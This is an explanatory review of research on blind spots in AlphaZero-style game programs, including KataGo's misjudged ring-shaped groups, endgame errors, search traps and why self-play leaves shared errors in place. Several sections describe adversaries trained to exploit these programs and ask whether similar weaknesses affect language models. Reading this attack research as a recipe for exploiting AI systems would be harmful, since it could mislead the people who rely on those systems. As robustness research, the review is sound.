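4. White plays move 7, which leaves two points where White could secure the group. If Black takes one, White takes the other and lives.

After White's first move, the value network gave Black 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1 (a 99.5% chance of winning), although White was already winning by force. The search eventually corrected Black's value to −0.95. The solver needed 22,992 positions to complete the proof with stored patterns and 251,137 without them.

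The group's life is settled after just seven moves in this line, so a very distant outcome can't explain the error. Shih and colleagues suspect that such shapes were too rare in training, though they did not count them. In a second problem of this type, the network gave White 0.99 in a position that Black wins. One move later it still favoured White, by 0.61. In a problem without this technique, it misjudged the positions after the first two moves of the solution and was right from the third. The errors shrank as the solution progressed, but each move also made the position simpler and perhaps more familiar.

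Shih and colleagues did not measure whether longer solutions led to more errors. An amateur player chose the seven problems because they were interesting, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate either.

For one problem, Cho's dictionary gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that a second one works too.

### KataGo against an endgame solver

Husna and Martin Müller at the University of Alberta tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems with exact solutions. The problems came from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a tiny mistake loses the game.

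Late in a game, safe stones often divide the board into regions that don't affect each other. The solver analyses each region separately and calculates how much every possible move there would gain. If one move gains at least as much as any other under all circumstances, the solver plays it without reading further. Otherwise it searches among the best candidates. This lets it solve problems more than 60 moves long. The hardest problem in the set, C.11, has 29 separate regions, and an ordinary search would have to consider the many orders in which the players could move among them.

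The solver could not prove that all the stones in the original problems were safe, so the researchers also used modified versions with clearer boundaries. They created more test positions by using the solver to play out nine of the modified problems perfectly, and by simplifying C.11 so that only some of its regions remained open.

The table shows how often KataGo chose a move that preserved the best result. The weak network has six blocks and the strong one 18. Each figure is an average of five runs, because KataGo's choices vary.

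| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network alone was wrong on about 40% of the composed problems, and with a small search it was still wrong on about a quarter. It did much better on the other two sets, but those are easier because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while most of the composed problems have only one or two.

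Small error rates add up over a game. KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, all won for White, and lost 11 games. At the table's error rate of 1.7% per move, about six independent decisions would be enough to lose a tenth of the games. Having more decisions to make therefore makes a long endgame harder to win, even if no single decision is harder.

Some of the lost positions look simple. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis on which the paper is based, shows a 9×9 board with several long corridors, narrow passages of empty points that the players close off one move at a time. Moves in different corridors differ in value by a fraction of a point. KataGo's network has not learned these differences well, and it often ranks capturing a stone above a move that is worth slightly more.

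Husna's thesis also comes closest to measuring distance in Go. It groups the endgames by the number of points the solver could not yet prove safe for either side. The weak network sometimes failed with only three such points left. The strong network made mistakes only in larger endgames, and with 100 visits it made few even there. More unproven points usually mean more moves until the end of the game, but also more moves to choose from and more regions to compare. Husna did not record the length of each solution, so the test can't separate these effects.

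The test also cannot rule out that KataGo makes these mistakes because it rarely saw such positions in training. Real games seldom produce boards with so many corridors and a margin of exactly half a point, and nobody has counted how often they occur in KataGo's training. The results also describe KataGo as it was a few years ago, before its 28-block and Transformer networks.

### More search and worse moves

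Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the composed problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With 22 problems in a set, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so part of the decline could be chance. But on some problems, more search did replace a winning move with a losing one.

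In the modified version of C.11, KataGo started choosing P9, one of four winning moves, at around 1,600 visits. With a larger search it switched to C5, which loses. Its win estimates after search were high for both winning and losing moves, so small fluctuations determined which move it played.

KataGo never solved problem C.3, in which K1 is the only winning move. The policy network gave K1 a prior of 10% and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even when the researchers extended the search beyond 200,000 visits, KataGo only switched among the three losing moves. From about 25,600 visits, nearly all the visits went to one of them, F11. A prior of 10% is enough for a move to receive plenty of visits, so a low prior can't explain this failure as it does the failure to find Lee Sedol's wedge. The value network must have misjudged the positions that followed K1.

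KataGo was much less confident here than with ring-shaped groups. According to Haque, Husna and colleagues, it gave White a 30% to 34% chance of winning C.3, when the correct figure is 100%. A user who sees that estimate can at least tell that the game is close.

### Chess endgames and the distance to mate

Chess provides a better test of distance because its endgames have complete solutions. Pieces leave the board as the game goes on, and researchers have calculated the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. *Endgame tablebases* record these results and the number of moves to checkmate. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, a chess program adapted from Leela Zero that learns in the same way.

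Haque tested all the positions in selected endgames with three or four pieces, and a sample from one with five (king, queen and rook against king and queen). A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower. The weak network was an early version from the same training run as the strong one. The first two rows combine the results for six four-piece endgames, which total 20.6 million positions.

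| Network and endgame | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, four pieces | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Strong, four pieces | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Strong, five pieces | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

Training and search both greatly reduced errors. With 1,600 visits, the strong network made 89 mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions. Without search, its error rate was about eight times as high with five pieces as with four, though the five-piece figure comes from a single, particularly difficult endgame and the four-piece figure covers several.

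Haque then sorted the positions by *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the number of half-moves (moves by one player) until checkmate with best play. In a drawn position, it is the same count after whichever losing move delays checkmate longest, which indicates how far ahead the program may have to look to see that the move loses.

The network alone made errors most often at depths where few positions exist, including some very shallow ones, so errors did not simply increase with depth. The same was true in the five-piece endgame. The network was therefore more reliable on common distant wins than on rare close ones. This is the clearest measured link between distance and error in any of these studies, and it supports rarity as the explanation. However, Haque counted how many positions exist at each depth, not how many appeared in Leela Chess Zero's training. The two counts are probably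 correlated, but Haque lists checking this as future work.

With a search of 400 visits, the mistakes at shallow depths disappeared and those that remained were at greater depths, where the number of positions no longer mattered. In the five-piece endgame, the error rate also tended to be higher at greater depths, but Haque found no simple relationship. Haque, Husna and colleagues reported that a small search removed every error at depths below 35 half-moves. This can't hold for all the endgames, because Haque's thesis includes a position with a depth of 23 that the program misplayed at 400 visits.

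Distance therefore seems to matter mainly because it limits which errors the search can correct, as it did with KataGo's rings. But a distant outcome does not cause an error by itself. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, which takes 131 half-moves, the network gave its highest prior to a winning first move, and the search kept that move throughout. Haque did not test whether the program could play the remaining 130 half-moves correctly.

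One of Haque's positions shows how search can make a choice worse. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn to d4. Both pawns then reach the end of the board and become queens, and White gives three checks in a row. The last check forces Black's king to move, and White captures the queen behind it.

The policy network gave the winning move a slightly higher prior, 35.6% against 34.8% for the king move Kb3, which only draws. But the value network rated the position after Kb3 slightly higher. For most of the pawn race it rated White's chances as little better than a draw, and its evaluation showed a win only at the third check, 15 half-moves after the start. The program therefore played Kb3 with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits the search began to reach the decisive positions, and from 2,700 the program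 played the winning move.

As visits accumulate, the value network's outputs outweigh the prior in the search formula. A larger search can then override a correct prior until it reaches positions that the value network judges correctly, which can take a long time. In a five-piece position with a depth of 43, the program chose a winning move with up to 36 visits, then preferred drawing moves until it exceeded 80,000 visits.

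### Simpler games with complete solutions

More recent tests on simpler games also support rarity as the explanation, but they don't rule out distance. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

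On a 10×11 Chomp board, the program matched the solver in only 47% of the positions that had a winning move. In all 60 test games it made its first such mistake on the opening move, and it played consistently well only near the end, when few squares were left. This pattern would fit a problem with distance, but it could also come from training, where the same small leftover shapes appear often however the game began, while middle-game positions vary much more.

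The program had no such trouble in sample games on a 10×10 board, where the first player can win by a simple mirroring strategy. It failed on the smaller 9×10 board, so board size can't fully explain the failure.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves to the training targets, without changing the search or the rest of the training method. The new program played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake, even though the end of the game was no closer. It was right in 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. In Connect Four the same change helped less, raising agreement with the solver from 79% to 85%. The Connect Four solver prefers faster wins, so some of the disagreements may have been slower wins rather than mistakes.

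*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) measures rarity more directly than Haque could. The researchers trained AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position, and counted how often each one had come up during training. The program learned to play optimally, but its value network still misjudged many positions, sometimes giving the losing side a very high chance of winning. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. These errors don't hurt the program as long as its games stay within familiar positions, but an opponent can deliberately steer play into unfamiliar ones, as KataGo's adversary did with ring-shaped groups.

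## Why self-play leaves these errors in place

A value network tends to misjudge positions that rarely came up in its training, but rarity alone does not explain why millions more games fail to correct these errors. In self-play, both players use the same network. If it misjudges a position, both players make the same mistake, and the game usually ends as the network predicted. Bill Spight called this "mutual blindness" in January 2018, in Uberdude's thread about Leela Zero's trouble with ladders. He added that the problem is not specific to AI, because two people who share a blind spot also find it hard to learn from each other.

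### How a shared error survives training

Suppose Black has a large group that looks safe, but White can capture it by force and win. The network gives Black a 99% chance of winning. Training then preserves the error in four steps:

1. White's search briefly examines the first move of the capture. The network still rates Black's group as safe after that move, so it looks no better than the alternatives, and White plays elsewhere.
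2. Black doesn't defend, because Black's search uses the same network. The group survives and Black wins.
3. The program stores the position with a Black win as the result, and training pushes the value network further toward that answer.
4. The program also stores how many visits each move received. The capturing move received few, so the policy network keeps giving it a low prior, and the next search neglects it again.

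If, for example, such a position comes up once in 100,000 games and White plays the refutation in 1% of those, perhaps because of random noise in the search, the refutation appears in only one game in 10 million.

| Training games | Games with the position | Games with the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (what AlphaGo Zero trained on at any one time) | 5 | 0.05 |
| 4.2 million (KataGo's main run in 2019) | 42 | 0.42 |
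| 20 million (ELF OpenGo) | 200 | 2 |

KataGo would probably never have played the refutation in its 2019 run. ELF might have played it twice, but if it trained on a moving window like AlphaGo Zero's, each game would have dropped out of the training data long before the next was played.

More self-play games alone would not correct the error. Black wins 99% of the games with this position and loses 1%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Black's average result is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, which corresponds to a 99% chance of winning. A network trained on a billion examples would still estimate 99%. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the value network estimates the result under the program's current way of playing. The 99% estimate is completely wrong for the position, but training doesn't correct it because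 it accurately predicts self-play results.

The estimate changes only if White starts to play the refutation more often. If White played it in 10% of games, the average result would correspond to a 90% chance of a Black win, and if White played it in half of them, to 50%. As the estimate fell, the search would favour the refutation more and the correction would accelerate, but it is difficult to get this process started.

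Resignation makes these errors harder to correct through self-play. A program that resigns when it evaluates its position as almost certainly lost may do so as White before it tries anything unusual, and AlphaGo Zero played only a tenth of its self-play games with resignation disabled. A position can also disappear from the training data because one side avoids it. If White wrongly evaluates the position as bad, it will choose a different line earlier in the game when one is available, as KataGo did for a while in its training on problem 120.

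Self-play does expose some shared errors. A member called moha objected to Spight that a losing player has a reason to play out a ladder that neither side can read, because the gamble might win the game. The opening question in MikeKyle's thread rests on the same idea, that a network might learn to treat ladders as coin tosses, seeking them when losing and avoiding them when winning. But this works only if the network's estimates reflect the uncertainty. KataGo's estimates for rings are above 99%, so a losing player has no reason to prefer attacking the ring to any other gamble.

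### When search corrects the network

One objection to this account is that the players also use search to choose each move. If the search finds the refutation, the program plays it and records it as the best move, and White wins the game. AlphaZero's training method is designed to correct the network in this way. With unlimited visits, Monte Carlo tree search eventually finds the best move.

Search corrects an evaluation error when it can reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. The network then learns to recognize the danger a few moves earlier, and the correction can spread to still earlier positions. The network probably learns most ordinary tactics this way.

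In training, however, the search has to do this with far fewer visits than it gets in a match. In KataGo's 2019 run, Wu used a full search of 600 visits, later 1,000, on only a quarter of the turns. On the others, KataGo used 100 to 200 visits and did not record the positions for training. This produced more games for the same computation, which helps the value network because each game supplies only one result. Without it, KataGo needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength. But 1,000 visits are far too few to expose the ring. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo solved none of their six three-move traps with 5,000 visits, and most of them only with 250,000 or more. KataGo's later training may have used larger searches, but almost certainly not that large. A user with a powerful computer can therefore find refutations that KataGo never plays in training.

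### Search traps

The search fails at 5,000 visits, even though three moves is a short distance, partly because of how Monte Carlo tree search combines its results. The older method, *minimax* search, examines every move to a fixed depth and assumes that each player chooses the best one, so a single refutation settles the value of a move, however many harmless replies there are. Monte Carlo tree search instead averages over all its visits. If 98% of the visits after a move go to harmless replies worth 0.8 and 2% go to a reply that wins the game for the opponent (−1), the average is 0.76, which is a high value for a losing move.

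*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies this weakness in chess. It defines a *search trap* as a position, reached by a bad move, in which the opponent has a short forced win. The trap's *level* is the length of that win, and a minimax search one step deeper always detects it. The paper also tests an early form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network, with a similar amount of computation. The table shows the search's estimate of the losing move's value for one board at each level. The correct value is −1 in every row.

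| Trap level | Estimate for the move it ranked best | Estimate for the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, the search gave almost the same value to a lost position as to the best one available. When it was started inside the traps and allowed to examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it solved the level-3 trap, but its estimate for the level-5 trap never fell below −0.15. It spent nearly 70% of its time beyond the depth at which the opponent could win, so it failed because it searched the wrong lines, not because it searched too shallowly.

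Ramanujan and colleagues found traps of this kind in about 12% of grandmaster positions after 47 half-moves. They thought such traps were very unlikely in Go, where a game does not end abruptly and the result depends on territory all over the board. This plausibly explained why Monte Carlo search had worked so much better in Go than in chess. But the capture of a forty-stone ring decides a game of Go even if play continues for another hundred moves. Their second paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), has a concept that fits this case better, the *soft trap*, in which the opponent can force a large advantage instead of an immediate win. They found at least one soft trap in 52% of 50 grandmaster games.

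The second paper also works out how hard it is for an average to recover. Suppose the search has visited a position *n* times, with an average of *q* for the player who can in fact win. If every later visit follows the winning line and scores +1, the number of extra visits needed to raise the average to *t* is

extra visits = n · (t − q) / (1 − t)

After 10,000 visits with an average value of −0.9, the search needs 9,000 more visits to bring the average to zero and about 53,000 to bring it to 0.7. It can change its move before the average has fully recovered, but the longer it has followed a mistaken evaluation, the more visits it needs to correct the average.

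To see how distance affects this, Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial games with two choices at every turn. In one set, the first player had to choose between a branch with a forced win and a branch that looked better on average but could be refuted by the opponent. When both the forced win and the refutation were close, the search needed 36 visits if its first samples happened to favor the right branch and 148 if they did not. When the refutation was deep, it needed 560 and 3,800 visits, respectively.

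Search time grew exponentially with the depth of the decisive moves. Each choice the opponent makes leads to a different position, in which the winner must again find the right move. If the opponent has two choices at each turn, they can steer the game into 2⁵ = 32 positions over 10 half-moves and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over 20. In a one-player puzzle, depth alone would not have this effect, because no opponent keeps changing the position. A ladder is closer to the puzzle, since the fleeing side has only one sensible reply at each step, and a search with good priors can follow it for sixty moves. Search time therefore depends on how many choices the opponent has as well as on depth.

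These experiments used programs much weaker than KataGo, with random playouts or a conventional chess evaluation instead of a learned network. A network with good priors can direct most visits to a refutation. In the 2012 chess tests, a Monte Carlo search with a conventional evaluation and 50,000 visits played about as well as a minimax search of depth two. Leela Chess Zero also averages over its visits, yet Tseng and colleagues note that a Transformer version won a major computer chess cup. A chess network has many opportunities to learn traps through self-play because they are common in the game. Rings are rare in Go, so KataGo's network does little to guide its search through the traps they contain.

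According to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), Baier and Winands added shallow minimax searches at various stages of a Monte Carlo search, for games with many tactical traps. Their method needs no evaluation function because the minimax searches look only for finished games. This would do little for KataGo, since capturing a ring does not finish the game. It would also require a lot of computation, because with 250 legal moves per turn, there are about 15.6 million three-move sequences to check.

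### Why the network learns the wrong rule

If the network had learned a correct method for judging groups, the method would work on rings even if they never came up in training, and neither a shared opponent nor a shallow search would matter much. Counting liberties is simple, and a beginner can do it as easily for a ring as for a line.

Wu suspects that KataGo passes a running count from stone to stone, which goes wrong only on large rings. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he contrasts this with the correct rule, which is to find all the empty points next to a group and count each once. The correct rule is more elegant, but the running count needs less memory. Large rings are so rare that the two rules give the same count in almost all training positions, so a small advantage in simplicity is enough to determine which one KataGo learns.

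The network's architecture also favours shortcuts. A KataGo network has no loop that can repeat one instruction, such as "pass the count to the next stone", until there are no stones left. Each layer has its own parameters, so every layer that needs this step has to learn it separately. Few positions require passing a count along forty stones, so the network probably gets little practice at it. A standard Transformer also has separate parameters in each layer, which may be one reason the Transformer program of Tseng and colleagues misjudged rings too.

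In a race between two groups, a player needs to know how many moves it takes to capture each one, which often differs from its exact liberty count. If a group has two liberties but the attacker must protect a stone before safely filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves. A ko can make the number depend on the rest of the board. A simple rule would need many exceptions, so it is unsurprising that a network instead learns approximations that fit common fights.

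There is good evidence that the networks learn some things as a patchwork of local rules. Leela Zero's largest network has a separate mechanism for ladders in each of the four directions, and it does worse on ladders of unusual length. An older Leela Zero network gave Black a 69% chance of winning when White could capture more than twenty stones on the next move. After training on one shape of ring, KataGo lost to another.

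KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo trained separately, yet all four misjudged rings in Wu's tests. A patchwork of memorized cases does not fully explain this, because programs that had each memorized their own cases should fail in different places. The shared error looks more like one fairly general rule that is wrong. Training can also produce rules that extend beyond the examples. The single channel that detects distant stones in Leela Zero worked across 50 different pairs of boards, and KataGo learned to respond to individual liberties throughout problem 120.

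Most plausibly, the original error comes from a general rule, and the repairs have only added exceptions to it. When one kind of ring is added to the training, the network can either replace the rule or learn an exception, and an exception is usually easier to learn. Nobody has traced the whole calculation inside a network, so this remains an inference from the positions that programs get right and wrong.

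### Forcing the search to try unlikely moves

The noise that AlphaZero-style programs add to their priors is supposed to make them try surprising moves. Wu noticed that this often fails even when the noise picks a good move. The first evaluation after it may be bad, and then the search drops the move without looking further. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to each move at the start of the search, once the move has received its first:

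minimum visits = √(2 · P · N)

Here P is the prior after adding noise and N is the total number of visits so far. Noise makes up a quarter of P. If a move with an original prior of one in ten thousand, like Lee Sedol's wedge, receives a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 2.5%, and it gets at least five visits in a search of 600.

Most moves that the noise selects are bad, and the policy network should not learn to play them, so after the search KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good. Without forced visits and this subtraction, KataGo reached 1,276 Elo instead of 1,329 in the two-day runs and needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. With that Elo difference, the stronger version would win about 58% of games between the two.

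The gain is modest, and it measures overall strength, not the number of blind spots. Five visits can reveal a good move whose value becomes clear after one or two replies, but not a capture that needs several more exact moves, especially since KataGo forces visits only for its next move and not deeper in the search. It also turns off the noise on the three-quarters of turns that use a small search.

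### Starting games from other positions

Self-play can also reach unusual positions by starting games from them. AlphaZero starts every game from the empty board and varies its choices only in the first few moves, so it explores the later stages much less. KataGo samples the first few moves of a game from its policy network, and sometimes returns to an earlier position to try a different move.

Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games, or from the searches during those games, and starts many of its games from a randomly chosen one. These games are shorter, so the program gets about twice as many game results to learn from for the same number of training positions. On a 9×9 Go board, four versions of Go-Exploit won between 75% and 80% of games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training, and between 64% and 67% at the end. The value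 network's average squared error on positions from its own games fell from 0.293 to between 0.214 and 0.241. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit's way of varying its games helped more than KataGo's, which helped only slightly.

These results are less encouraging for blind spots, because Trudeau and Bowling measured error against the results of self-play, so a mistake that both sides share does not count. Choosing from the archive at random also leaves rare positions rare. If one game in 100,000 contains the dangerous group, only about one archived game in 100,000 will too. Archiving positions from the search could help more, because the search includes moves that the program considered but did not play, and one of these might be a refutation. In the tests on Go, however, this version was not clearly better than the one that used only positions from games.

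A method from 2026 chooses its starting positions more carefully. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, look for positions where the program's estimates differed most from the final result. They call this difference *regret* and define it as the average of

(V − z)²

over the rest of the game, where V is the estimate after search for the chosen move and z is the result. An additional output of the network learns to rank positions by regret, including those that came up only in the search. The program keeps the worst 100 or so and starts half of its games from them. If it replays a position and predicts the result correctly, that position's score falls and others take its place.

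On a 9×9 Go board, small networks trained from scratch with the method finished 76 Elo ahead of those trained with AlphaZero and 96 ahead of those trained with Go-Exploit. Another test started from a strong network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After further training, its win rate was 70.2% with ordinary training, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with the new method. Choosing positions at random seems to stop helping once the program plays most of them well.

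Tsai and colleagues also followed individual mistakes. In one position, White could win only by creating a standoff, or seki. The program's win rate from that position against an ordinary AlphaZero network rose from 47% to more than 90% in a few rounds of training. In a second position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%, so what the program learned carried over. But the program was already winning nearly half the time at the start, so its games were probably exposing the mistake regularly.

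The example from the start of this section is much harder. When White misses the refutation, Black wins as predicted and the regret is (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004, so the program's evaluation appears almost perfect. If White does play the refutation and the estimate stays wrong until just before the capture, the regret is close to (0.98 + 1)² = 3.92, almost the maximum. The average for Go positions that entered the collection was 0.655, so this one would rank at the top. The program would then replay it often, rather than encountering it once in 100,000 games.

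The position might not stay stored long enough for White to find the refutation again. After each replay, the program averages the old score with the new one. If White keeps missing the refutation, the score falls to 1.96, then 0.98, then 0.49, and after three replays the position no longer stands out. If White finds the refutation in 1% of games, the chance of seeing it in those three replays is only about 3%. The chance is higher if training on the first game has already made the refutation more likely, or if the stored position comes after the refutation has begun. The method should therefore give the program more practice with a weakness that self-play occasionally reveals, but it is unlikely to find one that self-play never reveals. In Go, Tsai and colleagues tested the method only on a 9×9 board, and they did not test it against an adversary trained to exploit the program.

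When people already know the weakness, they can supply the positions themselves, as Wu did with rings. A member in an *Ars Technica* article about Go passed on the idea of also training KataGo on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board are joined and rings come up more often.

### Training against different opponents

All these methods still make the program play against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is the underlying problem, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives the program little reason to explore. They suggest two alternatives from research on other games, but did not try either on Go. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), each new player trains to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones and then joins the group. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, learns by a method meant to approach a strategy that no opponent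 can exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego has vastly more possible lines of play than Go, so size alone need not rule such methods out.

A population helps only if its members find different weaknesses. One participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described how this could fail. Suppose a network can't recognize rings in general. It loses to rings in the top left corner and learns to be careful there, so its opponent starts making rings in the top right. The network learns to be careful in that corner but forgets the first, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely.

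The nine rounds of attack and defence against KataGo are the closest thing to a test so far. The later networks kept beating the earlier adversaries but lost to new variations of the ring, so forgetting was not the main problem. Keeping old opponents in the population would protect a program against attacks it has already met, but the program would still have to learn a rule that covers new ones.

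## What the Go failures can and cannot show about other learned planners

KataGo's errors with rings matter outside Go if they reflect a general weakness in learned judgement. Earlier attacks of this kind had beaten simulated robots, but those robots performed below human level, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. KataGo is superhuman at Go, so a lack of skill can't explain its losses. Wang and colleagues conclude that "improvements in capabilities do not always translate into adequate robustness", and they warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

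### Why researchers expect the problem elsewhere

If attackers can find reliable ways to beat KataGo with a tenth of its training computation, other systems probably have similar weaknesses. This argument depends on KataGo having been an unusually hard target. In 2023 it was much further ahead of humans than systems for broader tasks such as language were, and self-play had trained it against an opponent that was trying to win. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and that a Go program need not, in principle, give up strength to become harder to exploit, because perfect play achieves both.

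Wang and colleagues also state the main reservation, that "it is possible Go-playing AI systems are unusually vulnerable". They may be, for two reasons. In Go, whether forty stones are captured can depend on one liberty, so a small counting error can reverse the result. KataGo also learned from games against itself, while a language model learns from text by millions of people, who do not all share one blind spot.

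The Go results also suggest that a system's confidence is unreliable in rare positions. KataGo's win estimate usually stayed above 99% until just before it lost a ring, so a user waiting for the estimate to fall would have noticed the danger too late. A less extreme estimate can indicate that the game is close, as it did in the endgame problem that KataGo never solved. But a very high estimate does not show that the program has learned to judge that kind of position.

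### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

At about the same time as the work on KataGo, Timbers, Bard and colleagues used a similar method to train an opponent to beat a separate copy of AlphaZero (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). The opponent's search used AlphaZero's own policy network to predict AlphaZero's replies.

They attacked two versions, which differed in what the value network learned to predict:

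| Value network's target | Wins against the other version | Losses to the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Final result of the game | 23% | about 20% |
| The program's own estimate 25 moves later | 77% | about 40% |

The stronger version lost about twice as often as the weaker one when each played an opponent trained to beat it. Someone who compared the two only by playing them against each other would have chosen the one easier to exploit. The 25-move target may have made long-range errors worse. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, its estimate 25 moves later may repeat the mistake, whereas the final result reflects any capture before the end. Timbers and colleagues did not test this explanation.

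AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in these games. The attack worked better when the opponent trained first against AlphaZero with a single visit, then against gradually larger searches. Timbers and colleagues report a resulting win rate of around 90%, but Wang and colleagues read the results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this copy of AlphaZero played at least as well as a top-200 professional when using 800 visits.

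This makes it unlikely that KataGo was vulnerable only because of how Wu built it. But Timbers and colleagues do not describe how their opponent won, so it may have used rings or exploited a different weakness. All the separately trained programs that misjudge rings also learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so the evidence covers several programs and two kinds of network but only one general method of training.

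### Attackers, human mistakes and reasoning in words

One objection is that most of these failures appear only when an opponent looks for them. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, and people used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited them. A system that plans deliveries or schedules repairs has no opponent searching for situations it handles badly, and it might never encounter them.

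This is a good reason not to treat the adversary's 97% win rate as a failure rate in normal use. But AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol and many of the ladder errors happened in ordinary games, where nobody had trained a program to cause them. Timbers and colleagues point out that an opponent can also create unfamiliar positions by playing badly. Outside games, a change in circumstances could also put a planner in an unfamiliar situation.

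Humans also misjudge distant outcomes, as Fujisawa's study group did in problem 120, so it would be unfair to expect a learned planner to avoid every such mistake.

Misjudging the ring is a different kind of mistake, however. The ring is often fewer than ten moves from capture, and Tseng and colleagues describe the shape as one that "amateur humans easily learn". Human players mostly fail when a position is deep and complicated, and they can usually apply an explanation of one mistake to similar positions. KataGo failed in positions that are simple for a person, and training on one kind of ring did not protect it against others.

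Another objection is that a Go program can't reason about a strange position in words. A person who is unsure about a ring can count its liberties one by one instead of relying on a first impression. With more time, KataGo can only examine more positions, and it evaluates them all with the same network. A language model could write out the count or write a short program to do it, which might prevent an error like KataGo's. But it would first have to notice that its quick judgement needed checking, and an estimate of 99% gives little reason to check.

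Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about extra reasoning. They regard KataGo's tree search as a substantial form of simulation and self-reflection, yet the adversary still won most games against even the largest search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a study of a chess network, describes a language model trained to reason as guiding a search over possible lines of thought, with successful ones feeding back into its training. If this training resembles self-play, such a model could keep a blind spot in the same way, by rarely trying the line of thought that would expose it. Unlike KataGo's search, however, written reasoning can apply a method that the model's quick judgement does not use. The Go experiments don't test how much that helps.

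### How far ahead a chess network looks without search

Haque's endgame tests measured how far Leela Chess Zero was from checkmate when it made mistakes. Other researchers have examined the program's policy network for signs that it works out future moves without tree search. A network that calculates ahead might handle unfamiliar positions better than one that only recognizes patterns, so this research bears on whether the Go failures can be generalized to other learned planners.

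In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Transformer that keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning move and that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

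To test this, they used activation patching, as Du did for ladders, replacing the values of one square at a time with those from a slightly changed board that had a different best move. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the tenth layer, replacing the values on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds the network gives the move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

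Jenner and colleagues also found a single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small classifier to identify the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random parameters.

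Together, these tests are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. They do not show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because the puzzles were difficult and the network had solved them. The tests also followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The classifier's accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than with a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the network's limit. The effect of the fifth move varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved, so no single number describes how far ahead the network looks. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disrupting a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests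 that it compares alternatives.

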